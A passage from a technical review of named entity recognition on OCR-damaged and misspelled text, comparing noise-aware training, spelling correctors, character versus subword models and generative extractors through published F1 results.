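L_augm = L₀(x, y) + α × L₀(x′, y)

Stability training uses the tags only for the clean sentence. For the copy, it requires that the model's output stay close to its output on the clean sentence:

L_stabil = L₀(x, y) + α × Σᵢ KL(R(xᵢ) ‖ Q(x′ᵢ))

R(xᵢ) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible tags of the i-th word in the clean sentence, and Q(x′ᵢ) is the corresponding list for the corrupted word. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two lists are. It is the sum, over all tags, of each probability in R times the logarithm of its ratio to the same tag's probability in Q.

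Suppose the model gives "Baghdad" a 90% chance of being a place and a 10% chance of not being a name, and gives "Raghdad" 60% and 40%. The stability term for this word is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. The augmentation term, in a model that tags each word separately, is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If the model instead gives 60% and 40% for both spellings, the stability term drops to zero because the typo doesn't change the prediction, but the augmentation term is still 0.51 because it depends on the probability the model gives the correct label for the misspelled word.

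The table shows the scores on the 2020 OCR errors. Its last column gives the share of the drop from clean text that augmentation recovered.

| Source of the vectors | Standard training | Augmentation | Stability | Share won back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR and GloVe | 76.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 53% |
| BERT | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 49% |
| ELMo | 72.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 58% |
| GloVe and characters | 71.2 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 52% |

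About half of the lost points are recovered, with little effect on clean text, where scores changed by between −0.4 and +0.6 points in the eight English comparisons. The gains on misspelled text depend on the list of misspellings. BERT gained 9.8 points on the harmful list and 1.1 on the mild one, where it had lost fewer points. The largest gain in the study was on GermEval 2014, a German collection, where one tagger's score on misspelled text rose from 54.9 to 75.7.

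Augmentation usually did slightly better than stability training, but which method did better depended on the type of name. Among damaged words, standard training did worst on places and miscellaneous names. Stability training helped a little more with places, and augmentation with organisations. Namysl and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't try it.

Training with noise levels of 10% to 30% worked best, and any noise was better than none. A weight α of 5 lowered the scores on clean text.

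### Correcting the text first

Correcting the text before the tagger reads it seems simpler because the tagger stays unchanged. In 2020, Namysl and colleagues tried a spell checker but dropped it because it didn't help and lowered scores on clean text. In 2021 they tested two correctors, Hunspell and Natas. Hunspell is a widely used spell checker that looks words up in a dictionary. Natas is a neural network that translates misread words into correct ones. They trained it on words from a million sentences, with each word paired with Tesseract's reading of it.

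Both correctors did badly at first because they "corrected" words that were already right. Namysl and colleagues therefore added every word of the test set to the correctors' dictionaries, including all the names. No library could do this with its own scans, because it would have to know the correct text already. Even with this help, the correctors did worse than noise-aware training:

| Version of the test set | No remedy | Hunspell | Natas | Augmentation |
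|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract 4, image noise | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Tesseract 4, distorted text | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| Tesseract 3, no damage | 80.5 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 85.3 |

Natas reduced the number of wrong tokens in the distorted text by 25%, against 18% for Hunspell. Among tokens in names, however, it removed only 11% of the errors, while Hunspell removed 42%. Names are rare, so a corrector that learns from examples is trained on few of them, while a dictionary that happens to contain every name in the test has a large advantage.

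But Hunspell's 42% brought a gain of only 1.1 points. After correction, 8.8% of the name tokens were still wrong and the loss was 5.8 points, whereas the misspelled version of the test set had about as many wrong name tokens and a loss of 3.8 points. One likely reason is that the remaining errors are the hardest to repair. Another is that a wrong correction does more harm than the original error. The tagger may still recognise "Jerusalcm" as a place, but if a corrector turns it into another English word, the name is lost.

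A test without the added vocabulary shows how much harm this can do. In 2020, Huynh, Hamdi and Doucet, in *When to use OCR post-correction for named entity recognition?*, applied a program called SymSpell to the simulated scans of CoNLL-2003 described earlier. SymSpell compares each word with a dictionary and allows up to two insertions, deletions or substitutions. If several dictionary words are close enough, it takes the most frequent. It ignores the context. These are the scores of their best tagger, an LSTM:

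| CER | F1 without correction | F1 with SymSpell |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| 1.8% | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| 3.6% | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| 4.3% | 68.8 | 78.7 |
| 6.3% | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| 20.3% | 60.3 | 68.0 |

On the cleanest scans, correction cost 7.6 points. One casualty was the place "Al-ain", which became "Again". On scans with more errors it gained up to 10 points. Huynh and colleagues conclude that correction pays off above a CER of about 2% and a WER of about 10%. Their data have no version with a CER between 1.8% and 3.6%, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. (The WER column in their table is no help, since it seems to be out of order. It gives the version with a CER of 6.3% a WER of 23.7%, but the original study of these scans gives 20.0%.)

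After correction, the score stays between 77 and 80 (right-hand column) as the CER rises from 1.7% to 6.3%, so SymSpell itself must cause most of the remaining loss. A corrector like this puts a ceiling on the score, so correction helps only when the uncorrected text scores below that ceiling. The 2% threshold is therefore specific to SymSpell and its dictionary. A better corrector would have a higher ceiling and a lower threshold.

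Ai, Jiang and colleagues measured the effects of right and wrong spelling corrections separately in *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation* (2024). They added misspellings to CoNLL-2003 with the simple matrix at a noise level of 10%. Their tagger scored 88.8 without correction and 87.5 with Hunspell. When they kept only Hunspell's right corrections and restored the noisy word everywhere else, it scored 90.2. Hunspell's wrong corrections therefore lowered the score by 2.7 points, more than its right ones raised it. Natas's right corrections did not raise the score, and its wrong ones lowered it by almost 5 points.

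### Large language models as correctors

Large language models use the whole passage to correct a word, so they should make fewer mistakes like "Again". Results are mixed, and most studies measure only character errors.

The best recent evidence comes from the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026), which used historical newspapers and books in English, French and German. Four teams corrected OCR text without seeing the page images. The winning system, from the French national library and Mistral AI, reduced the average error from 2.26% to 0.50%, on a measure close to the character error rate (CER). Its preference score, the share of passages it improved minus the share it made worse, was 0.90.

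The winners continued training a 24-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens from the library's pre-1900 documents. They then trained it on pairs of noisy and correct text, some made with confusion matrices, the method Namysl and colleagues used to train taggers. The finished model's corrections went through a second check for invented, missing or overcorrected passages, and suspicious ones went back for up to three more attempts. This cut the share of suspicious corrections from 42% to 6%.

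Systems with less preparation did less well. One team only prompted an 8-billion-parameter model, which improved far more French passages than it damaged, with a preference score of 0.60. The French error rate still rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so the few damaged passages must have become much worse. On the cleanest German books, the best system reduced the error rate only from 0.40% to 0.29%.

Ehrmann and colleagues converted all text to lowercase and removed the punctuation before counting errors. That suits a search engine, but it gives full marks to a corrector that returns "jerusalem" for "lerusalem", and a tagger trained on clean English may still miss the name without its capital. The competition didn't run a tagger on the corrected text or count errors in names separately, so the fall from 2.26% to 0.50% can't be converted into a change in F1.

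Other 2026 results conflict on whether language models help. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), adding a language model increased character errors for every OCR system tested. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), the best combinations of OCR program and language model reduced the character error rate on historical newspapers to 1.53% and the word error rate to 4.93%. Smaller models tended to add text instead of correcting it. Differences in model size, model preparation and OCR quality probably explain much of the conflict. OCR quality matters because, when a text has few errors, a model has more correct text to damage than errors to fix.

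A corrector that also receives the page image has to guess less. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* describes a test on thirty pages from German city directories printed between 1754 and 1870. The model corrected the OCR text against the page image, which brought the CER below 1%. Extracting names from the corrected text was more accurate than extracting them directly from the image. However, thirty pages are a small sample, and city directories are lists of people, jobs and addresses.

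A corrector can learn to repair spacing and layout errors as well as wrong characters. In *REVISE*, Shim, Hong and Lim (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text with artificial errors, including split and joined words and lines read straight across two columns. Correction raised the share of searches that returned the right document among the first few results from 25.3% to 29.8% on one collection and from 65.8% to 66.7% on another. On the second collection, a corrector trained only on split and joined words did as well as one trained on all six kinds of error. The study didn't measure NER, but lost and added spaces are also among the errors that taggers handle worst.

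### Training without a clean copy

Both of Namysl and colleagues' loss functions require a clean version of every training sentence, but an archive may have only OCR output with labels added to it. Ai and colleagues worked under this restriction and tried to make up for the missing clean text by retrieving related text from elsewhere.

For each noisy sentence, they looked for similar passages in one of three ways. The first was a keyword search of Wikipedia. Keyword search needs at least one intact word, so the second method compared vectors of whole sentences, using a model they had trained to give a noisy sentence and its clean version similar vectors. The third searched the noisy training set, where a name garbled in one sentence might appear intact in another. They then attached the ten best results to the sentence, and XLM-RoBERTa, the tagger, read everything together but labelled only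 the original words.

Searching takes time, so they also trained the model to give similar output with and without the retrieved text. After that, it can work without a search.

On their most damaged version of CoNLL-2003, which they made with Tesseract and images containing both distortion and noise, the scores were:

| Tagger | F1 on the damaged text |
|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 71.5 |
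| Trained on noisy text | 79.8 |
| Trained on noisy text, with retrieval | up to 80.7 |
| Trained on noisy text, with the correct sentence attached | 89.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the noisy training text, which adds 8.4 points. Retrieval adds at most 0.9 points, and only about 0.2 if the tagger works without a search. The last row shows how much retrieval could add if the search always found the right sentence. Wikipedia rarely contains the sentence from a Reuters story, so the retrieved passages can help only with the names and the subject.

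The second collection, WNUT-17, consists of social media posts. Training on heavily misspelled text raised the score on such text from 12.5 to 24.7, and retrieval raised it to 28.9. But the same model scored only 34.1 on clean posts, where a model trained on clean text scored 58.2. Namysl and colleagues avoid this drop by keeping the clean sentences in the training data.

On WNUT-17 with OCR errors, training on noisy text lowered the scores. On the most damaged version, the model trained on clean posts scored 38.0 and the one trained on noisy posts scored 35.2. Retrieval raised the second model's score to about 38, roughly the same as the model trained on clean posts. Ai and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but they measure it against the model trained on noisy text. They don't discuss why noisy training lowered the scores. Label errors may be part of the reason, since they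 had to transfer the labels to the words Tesseract produced, and mistakes in this step would have entered the training data as well.

### When training noise and test noise share a recipe

A tagger trained on one program's errors may have learned to handle errors in general, or only the errors typical of that program. Testing it on the same program's errors can't show which. Ai and colleagues tested each noise-trained model only on clean text and on the kind of noise it was trained on, so either kind of learning could explain their gains.

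In 2020, Namysl and colleagues trained models on noise from the simple confusion matrix and tested them on noise from a matrix of real OCR confusions. Training on the real confusions instead was at most slightly better, so they concluded that one need not know the exact errors in advance. This contradicted earlier work on machine translation by Belinkov and Bisk, whose models became robust only to the kind of noise the models were trained on.

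But training and test noise in 2020 still came from the same three-step program, which spreads errors evenly. The study of 2021 removed this similarity. Namysl and colleagues used Tesseract 4 to read 10 million sentences that they had turned into images in 90 fonts. On the resulting pairs they trained a small neural network to "translate" correct words into misread ones. Its output contains clumps of errors much like those of real OCR, and it can stand in for the confusion matrix in noise-aware training. They tested the taggers on new images read by Tesseract 4, on the older Tesseract 3 and on human misspellings:

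| Noise in the training copies | Clean | Tesseract 4, distorted text | Tesseract 3 | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Simple matrix | 92.4 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Matrix of Tesseract 4's confusions | 92.6 | 89.2 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Learned generator | 92.8 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 90.9 |

On Tesseract 4 output, results improve as the training errors become more realistic. The learned generator gains 4.4 points over standard training. The simple matrix alone gains 3.0, and imitating Tesseract 4 adds 1.3.

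That gain disappears when the errors come from other sources. On Tesseract 3 and on the misspellings, taggers trained with the three kinds of noise score within 0.3 points of each other. In a further experiment with smaller sets of training pairs, taggers trained on noise from the learned generator scored slightly lower on these two test sets than those trained with the simple matrix, but on Tesseract 4 they scored higher with as few as 1,000 sentence pairs.

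The rest of the gain carries over. The simple matrix contains no information about any OCR program or typist, yet it recovers 44% of the loss on Tesseract 4, 42% on Tesseract 3 and 53% on the misspellings. In 2020, when the training and test noise came from the same program, the same tagger recovered 53% of the loss. Sharing a program therefore made the method look slightly better than it was, but most of the benefit was real.

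Correctors trained on artificial errors show a similar pattern in *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026). Random errors were often enough for two models with a good knowledge of English vocabulary. A third, which processes text byte by byte, did better on handwriting when trained on typical misreadings such as "rn" for "m", with a CER of 5.65% against 6.35% with random errors.

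If the OCR program that produced a collection is known, imitating its errors raises the score by about a point. On a mixed collection, the simple matrix does as well and needs no sentence pairs. Retraining the underlying language model may help more than either method. Namysl and colleagues trained FLAIR's language model on Tesseract 4's output and combined it with the simple matrix. The tagger then scored 90.4 on Tesseract 4, 87.3 on Tesseract 3 and 91.1 on the misspellings, the best results in all three columns. They compared it with the published FLAIR model, which was trained on different text, so part of the gain may be unrelated to noise.

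The Tesseract 3 and misspelling tests also have limits. The misspellings are real, but a program put them in random places and rarely in names. The Tesseract 3 images show single sentences in modern fonts. To transfer the labels, Namysl and colleagues matched each original word with Tesseract's output for it, so the tagger always received the right number of words. So neither the training nor the test included the split names and jumbled lines that made names disappear from the German index cards.

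## Subword, character-level and generative models on noisy text

In the 2020 test on OCR errors, the tagger that used BERT embeddings lost more points than the taggers that used LSTM language models. Broken subwords may be the reason, but BERT also differs from the LSTM models in architecture and training text. A better-controlled test compares transformers of the same size that take either subwords or single characters as input.

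### Characters against subwords

García-Pablos, Mandravickaitė and Veršinskienė (2023), in *On Checking Robustness on Named Entity Recognition with Pre-trained Transformers Models*, compared three twelve-layer multilingual transformers. mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, and Microsoft's mDeBERTa both take subwords as input, though mDeBERTa uses a newer method to choose them. Google's CANINE takes single characters, including spaces. For example, mBERT receives the surname "Henson" as "Hen" and "##son", while CANINE receives six letters. If someone types "henson", only one letter of CANINE's input changes, but mBERT may get entirely different pieces.

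The texts were English, Spanish and Dutch news stories from the CoNLL competitions, and the social media posts of WNUT-17. García-Pablos and colleagues made three noisy versions of each:

- Capitals: with a probability of 10% per word, the software writes the word in lower case, in upper case or with one random capital.
- Letters: with a probability of 5% per word, it repeats, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring ones.
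- Both together, which changes at most 14.5% of the words.

These are the F1 scores, averaged over three training runs. The noisy scores are the clean ones minus the published drops.

| Text | Model | Clean | Capitals | Letters | Both | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | CANINE | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 2.3 |
| | mBERT | 90.7 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 85.5 | 5.2 |
| | mDeBERTa | 88.3 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 5.0 |
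| Spanish news | CANINE | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 2.2 |
| | mBERT | 87.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| | mDeBERTa | 88.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 3.6 |
| Dutch news | CANINE | 87.8 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 6.0 |
| | mBERT | 90.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 9.1 |
| | mDeBERTa | 92.2 | 88.8 | 89.7 | 86.6 | 5.6 |
| English posts (WNUT-17) | CANINE | 41.3 | 37.1 | 35.8 | 33.2 | 8.1 |
| | mBERT | 44.1 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 35.2 | 8.9 |
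| | mDeBERTa | 48.3 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 41.6 | 6.7 |

On clean English news, mBERT beats CANINE by 0.6 points. CANINE leads by 1.7 points when only capitals change, by 0.3 when only letters change, and by 2.3 when both change. The 0.3-point lead is smaller than the usual variation between training runs (about 0.4). When both change, mBERT's score falls from its clean level by more than twice as many points as CANINE's.

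In Spanish and Dutch, CANINE also overtakes mBERT when the noise changes capitalization, but not when it changes only letters. It does not overtake mDeBERTa in either language. In Spanish, mDeBERTa's lead over CANINE shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.1 as noise increases. At that rate, CANINE would catch up at a little under twice the highest noise level tested.

García-Pablos and colleagues conclude that the character-based model resists noise better, which is true for English and Spanish news. In Dutch and on WNUT-17, however, mDeBERTa has both the highest clean score and the smallest drop, so a higher clean score doesn't always come with a larger drop.

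Subword tokenization can't be the whole explanation for the drops either. In Spanish, mBERT loses 3.4 points more than mDeBERTa, although both use subwords, while mDeBERTa loses only 1.4 points more than the character-level CANINE. mDeBERTa may have been better prepared for the noise because it was trained on web pages, which contain more typos and careless capitals than the Wikipedia text mBERT was trained on.

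García-Pablos and colleagues trained and tuned each model on text with the same kind of noise as the test, so all these comparisons show only how much noise lowers a model's scores even after training on similar noise. Models trained on clean text would probably lose more, and the three might rank differently.

They also scored the models on unique names, counting each once however often it occurred, so that a few frequent, easy names would not dominate the score. The drops changed by at most a point.

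### Which kinds of error cost most

In *The Effects of Data Quality on Named Entity Recognition*, Bhadauria, Sierra-Múnera and Krestel (2024) varied the kind and amount of noise and added it to either the training set or the test set. They tested three models of different generations: a conditional random field (CRF, a statistical model that scores whole sequences of tags), an LSTM with Flair's character-based vectors, and BERT. The datasets were CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes (a large English collection) and WNUT-16 (a set of tweets).

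Bhadauria and colleagues generated the errors with NLPAug, a library for altering text. The rates were 3% to 20% for misspellings, 5% to 25% for typing errors and 5% to 23% for OCR errors. They also cut words from the ends of pages, and combined all the kinds of error. If the errors in the heaviest combination affected words independently, they would damage 54% of the words.

With words missing, no model lost more than half a point on any of the three test sets, and the largest loss from cutting words in the training set was 1.4 points. But the software removed only one to ten words from every 450, about 1.2% of the text, so the test gives little evidence about heavily shortened text.

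Misspellings lowered scores less than typing errors or OCR errors did for all three models. As with Namysl and colleagues' lists, the likely reason is that collections of common misspellings contain few names. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in several languages, but found so few names among them that they used simulated keyboard errors for their NER test instead.

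Noise in the test set lowered scores far more than noise in the training set. When the training tweets had the heaviest combination of noise, Flair lost 2 points on clean test tweets, the CRF lost 5 and BERT lost 9. Flair and BERT each lost 26 points when the test tweets had the same noise. On CoNLL-2003, training on the heaviest combination lowered BERT's score on clean text only from 91.7 to 89.2.

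The largest loss was on OntoNotes, where typing errors in the test set lowered Flair from 85.0 to 23.0. This is hard to take at face value, because at most a quarter of the words contained errors, while Jaud and colleagues' Flair model still scored 45.4 on CoNLL-2003 with one wrong character in every word. The published error rates seem to count damaged words, so each damaged word may have had several wrong characters. The experiment may also have been faulty.

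### Absolute drop, relative drop and noisy F1

The drops so far have been absolute ones, C − N in points, where C is a model's F1 on clean text and N its F1 on noisy text. Two other common measures are the relative drop, (C − N) / C, which is the share of the clean score that the model loses, and the noisy F1, which is simply N. The three can rank the same models differently. These are the approximate results of Bhadauria and colleagues on the test tweets with the heaviest combination of errors:

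| Model | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 54 | 28 | 26 | 48% |
| BERT | 46 | 20 | 26 | 57% |
| CRF | 26 | 17 | 9 | 34% |

Flair and BERT lose the same number of points, but BERT loses a larger share of its score because it started lower. The CRF has the smallest drop by either measure, but it also has the lowest score on the noisy tweets. A model with a low clean score can't fall by many points, and one that never finds a name has a drop of zero. Flair has the highest score on the noisy tweets, so it is the best choice for finding names in them.

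The same problem affects a conclusion of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. They fine-tuned nine multilingual models, ranging from 179 million to 13 billion parameters, on clean sentences from Wikipedia. Then they tested them on the same kind of sentences with keyboard errors in 8% to 11% of the tokens. These are six of the models, with F1 averaged over up to five languages:

| Model | Parameters | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
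|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 179 million | 90.2 | 86.3 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 279 million | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5 | 1.2 billion | 52.6 | 50.6 | 2.1 | 3.9% |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 45.2 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 50.7 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 58.1 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

The largest mT5 has the smallest absolute drop on NER, but it loses the same share of its score as mBERT and scores half as much as mBERT on noisy text. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues call it the most robust model based on its absolute drops over three tasks, including NER. mT5's clean NER scores are very low and fall oddly between 1.2 and 13 billion parameters, so its training for the task probably went badly. All nine models had the same training settings for NER.

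BLOOM and Falcon do worst on both measures of the drop. BLOOM's average covers only English, Spanish and French, but mBERT lost 4.3 points on the same three languages, about half as much as BLOOM. BLOOM and Falcon were trained to predict the next word, so they read from left to right. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suspect that this suits NER less well than BERT's training, which uses the words on both sides. A left-to-right model that labels a damaged name as it reads can't use the words that follow the name.

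The drop from clean to noisy text is also misleading when a remedy lowers the clean score. Training BLOOM on noisy English sentences cut its absolute drop from 6.1 F1 points to 3.4, mostly because its clean F1 fell from 45.7 to 43.5. Its noisy F1 rose only from 39.6 to 40.1.

### Models that write out the names

A tagger labels the tokens it receives, whereas a generative model such as GPT-4o is given a text and an instruction, and writes a list of the names in the text, often in a fixed format that a program can read. The generative model can leave out names, invent them, or write a list that the program can't parse.

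Language models did poorly in early tests on old newspapers. *Named Entity Recognition in Historical Italian* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT on several historical collections, including the HIPE newspapers. OCR errors were among the things that lowered its accuracy, and language models also trailed models trained for the task. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* mentions a later test by Hiltmann and colleagues in which GPT-4o beat Flair and spaCy on a nineteenth-century German text. Neither Flair nor spaCy had been trained on that text, so a fine-tuned tagger might still have beaten GPT-4o.

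The same work compares extraction from correct text and from OCR text on the German city directories described earlier. The models had to fill in the first name, surname, occupation and address for each entry. The strict rate counts a field as correct if it is identical to the hand-checked answer, ignoring capitals. The fuzzy rate also accepts a similar string. These are the rates for names, in percent:

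| Model | Field | Strict, correct text | Strict, OCR text | Fuzzy, correct text | Fuzzy, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | First names | 95.7 | 91.3 | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| | Surnames | 94.9 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | First names | 92.1 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| | Surnames | 94.2 | 83.9 | 95.1 | 88.7 |

On surnames, Gemini loses 3.6 points by the strict rate and none by the fuzzy rate, while GPT-4o loses 10 and 6. The rates cover only eight of the ten directories, because the researchers left out the two for which a model returned the wrong number of rows. Counting these failures would lower the scores.

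*Mind the Gap* is more recent, but its model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, is small. Besides typos, it covers six other kinds of difficult text, such as sentences without punctuation. Over all seven kinds, with 100 separate clean sentences for comparison, the F1 scores were:

| System | Clean | Difficult | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 92.1 | 84.8 | 7.3 | 7.9% |
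| Presidio | 81.8 | 76.2 | 5.7 | 7.0% |
| spaCy | 75.5 | 69.1 | 6.4 | 8.5% |

Qwen has the highest score on difficult text and the largest absolute drop, while spaCy has the largest relative drop. But the three scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers scored each system only on the entity types it fully supports. For spaCy, these are persons and locations. Qwen's score also includes types such as phone numbers and email addresses, most of which are easier to find. On difficult text, spaCy found 95% of the persons and 46% of the locations, while Qwen found 78% and 47%. Qwen's large lead on typos, 86.9 against 52.2, therefore doesn't show that it is better at finding misspelled names.

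### Two related tasks

Controlled comparisons of taggers and generative models are easier to find for tasks other than NER. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) studied event detection in Bangla news, which means finding the word that announces an event (the trigger) and assigning the event one of 40 types. This resembles NER, but most triggers are ordinary words rather than names.

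All models were trained on clean news and tested on three sets: clean sentences, the same sentences with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words, and automatic transcripts of television news. The average drop is the clean score minus the mean of the scores on the two noisy sets. All scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Kind | Clean | Typing errors | Transcripts | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
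| BanglaBERT large | tagger | 68.9 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | tagger | 70.6 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | generative | 60.6 | 53.7 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | generative | 57.6 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 2.7 |

The generative models lose much less, but XLM-RoBERTa still has the highest score on typing errors. The transcripts come from different broadcasts, so noise may not explain all of the change in that column.

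The choice between BanglaBERT and Llama depends on how much of the text has typing errors. If a share p of the sentences is corrupted, the formula used for MultiCoNER 2 gives BanglaBERT a score of about 68.9 − 18.7p and Llama about 57.6 − 3.0p. The scores are equal at p = 0.72, so BanglaBERT is the better choice unless nearly three quarters or more of the sentences contain this much noise, even though its drop is six times as large. XLM-RoBERTa beats Llama at every share.

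On the version with 40% damaged words, Sijan and colleagues also separated errors in the trigger from errors in its context. When the trigger was damaged, the larger generative models beat the taggers. When only the context was damaged, most differences were not statistically significant, and XLM-RoBERTa often beat the smaller generative models.

Adding labelled transcripts to the training data raised Llama's score on typing errors from 54.6 to 61.6, close to XLM-RoBERTa's 62.3 under the same training. The transcripts also nearly doubled the number of training sentences, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to their noise.

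In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested generative models on key-value extraction, which means reading pairs such as "total" and its amount from forms and receipts. The benchmark has 136 configurations of five open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and uses both correct text and the output of three OCR programs. On one set of receipts, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters found over 99% of the fields, such as date and address, in both the correct text and the best OCR text. But the share of values it reproduced exactly fell from 68.7% on the correct text to 57.4% on the OCR text.

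The best model on correct text was not the best on OCR text in 10 of 27 comparisons. Six of these ten changes were in the share of fields found, and seven came from a set of only 47 forms. For exactly reproduced values, the best model changed in two of nine comparisons. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering test questions, cites a study of general language-model benchmarks by Romanou and colleagues, in which a single kind of change to the wording or spelling reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

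### Scoring a corrected name

If a noisy text contains "heads for Raghdad" and "Raghdad" is labelled as a place, a tagger that marks the word as a place gets full credit. A generative model may write "Baghdad", which is more useful to a reader but does not match the string in the text. Exact matching counts this as both a false positive and a missed name, as it does a wrong boundary, so a model can lose more by correcting a name than by missing it.

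*NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a study of language models on historical texts, reports that the model tended to correct "mistakes" in the source and to change hyphens. The researchers therefore used a fuzzy search to find each returned name in the source, allowing one error per five characters. A name of up to four letters must match exactly, while "Berlin" may have one error and "Düsseldorf" two. The search found every name.

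Studies of generative models differ in what they compare the answer with and how close it has to be:

| Study | Task | Answer compared with | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sijan and colleagues | Event detection | Noisy text | Same words and type |
| *Mind the Gap* | Personal data | Noisy text | Any overlap, same type |
| *NER4all or Context is All You Need* | NER | Source text, by fuzzy search | Any overlap, same type |
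| *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* | Directory entries | Correct text | Same string, or a similar one |
| Anvari | Key-value pairs | Correct text | Same value, with partial credit in a second score |

Sijan and colleagues' rule penalizes generative models the most, because a trigger that the model has respelled matches nothing in the text. Those models still did better on damaged triggers, so their advantage there is probably real. Accepting any overlap instead raised the best score on the English HIPE newspapers by 17 points, so such scores are not comparable with F1 under the CoNLL rule.

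Scoring against the correct text favours models that repair errors in names over models that copy them faithfully. In the city directories, the prompt told the models to extract everything exactly as written, but the strict rate compared their answers with the corrected text, so a model that followed the instruction was marked wrong on every name that OCR had damaged.

Fuzzy matching reduces this problem but introduces its own errors. The directory study used Jaro–Winkler similarity with a threshold of 0.9. This measure runs from 0 to 1, counts the letters that two strings share in roughly the same places, and adds a bonus for an identical beginning. "Schmidt" and "Schmitt", two different surnames, have a similarity of 0.94 with the usual bonus, so they would count as a match. "Dünker", Gemini's misreading of "Düntzer" when it read directly from the page image, has a similarity of 0.89 to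 the correct name and does not match.

Such mistakes may be rare. *Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of extracting information from documents with complex layouts, includes a hand check of 91 answers that exact matching rejected and fuzzy matching accepted. Fuzzy matching had a precision of 98.4% on these answers, so exact matching was wrong to reject almost all of them.

Dates and amounts need more care, because one wrong digit makes a different value. On one of Anvari's receipts, OCR turned the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", and Qwen returned 7/02/2018. Exact matching rejects both strings, but a reader can see that "7/0z018" is wrong, while Qwen's date looks correct.

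## Damaged names and new names: separating noise from unseen entities

A typo can hurt a model in two ways. If the training data label "Baghdad" as a place but never contain "Raghdad", a model given the misspelling can't use what it learned about the correct word. It also has to interpret a string with a wrong letter in it. If the surname "Ekeus" never appears in the training data, misspelling it as "Ekcus" does only the second kind of harm, because the model had learned nothing about the name.

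Researchers call a name seen if it occurs in the training data and unseen if it doesn't. A typo turns a seen name into an unseen string, so the drop in F1 on a noisy test set combines two effects. The model can no longer match the name to one it memorized, and it handles damaged text poorly. The distinction matters because a model that relies on memorized names will do badly on any text with new names, even without typos.

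Several studies have used clean text to measure how much models depend on memory. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) describes the two usual methods, which are to score seen and unseen names separately, or to test on a different dataset that shares fewer names with the training data.

### How many test names occur in the training data

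Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, counted the unseen persons, places and organisations in 19 English test sets. They make up 49.6% of the mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set, 45% in the news part of OntoNotes, 75% in one collection of tweets and 93% in another. Much of this variation comes from the amount of training data. The second tweet collection has only 321 names to train on, while the OntoNotes news has 33,676.

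Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, divided the unseen names further. They call a test mention an exact match if the training data contain the same string with the same type. It is a partial match if at least one of its words, ignoring words like "of", occurs in a training name of that type. All other mentions are new. These are the shares in the CoNLL-2003 test set:

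| Type | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Miscellaneous | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Organisations | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Persons | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| All | 52% | 20% | 28% |

News stories repeatedly mention the same countries and cities, while the people in them change. Comparing seen with unseen names in CoNLL-2003 therefore also largely means comparing places with people. Many person names partly match names in the training data, probably because first names recur.

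### Scores on seen and unseen names

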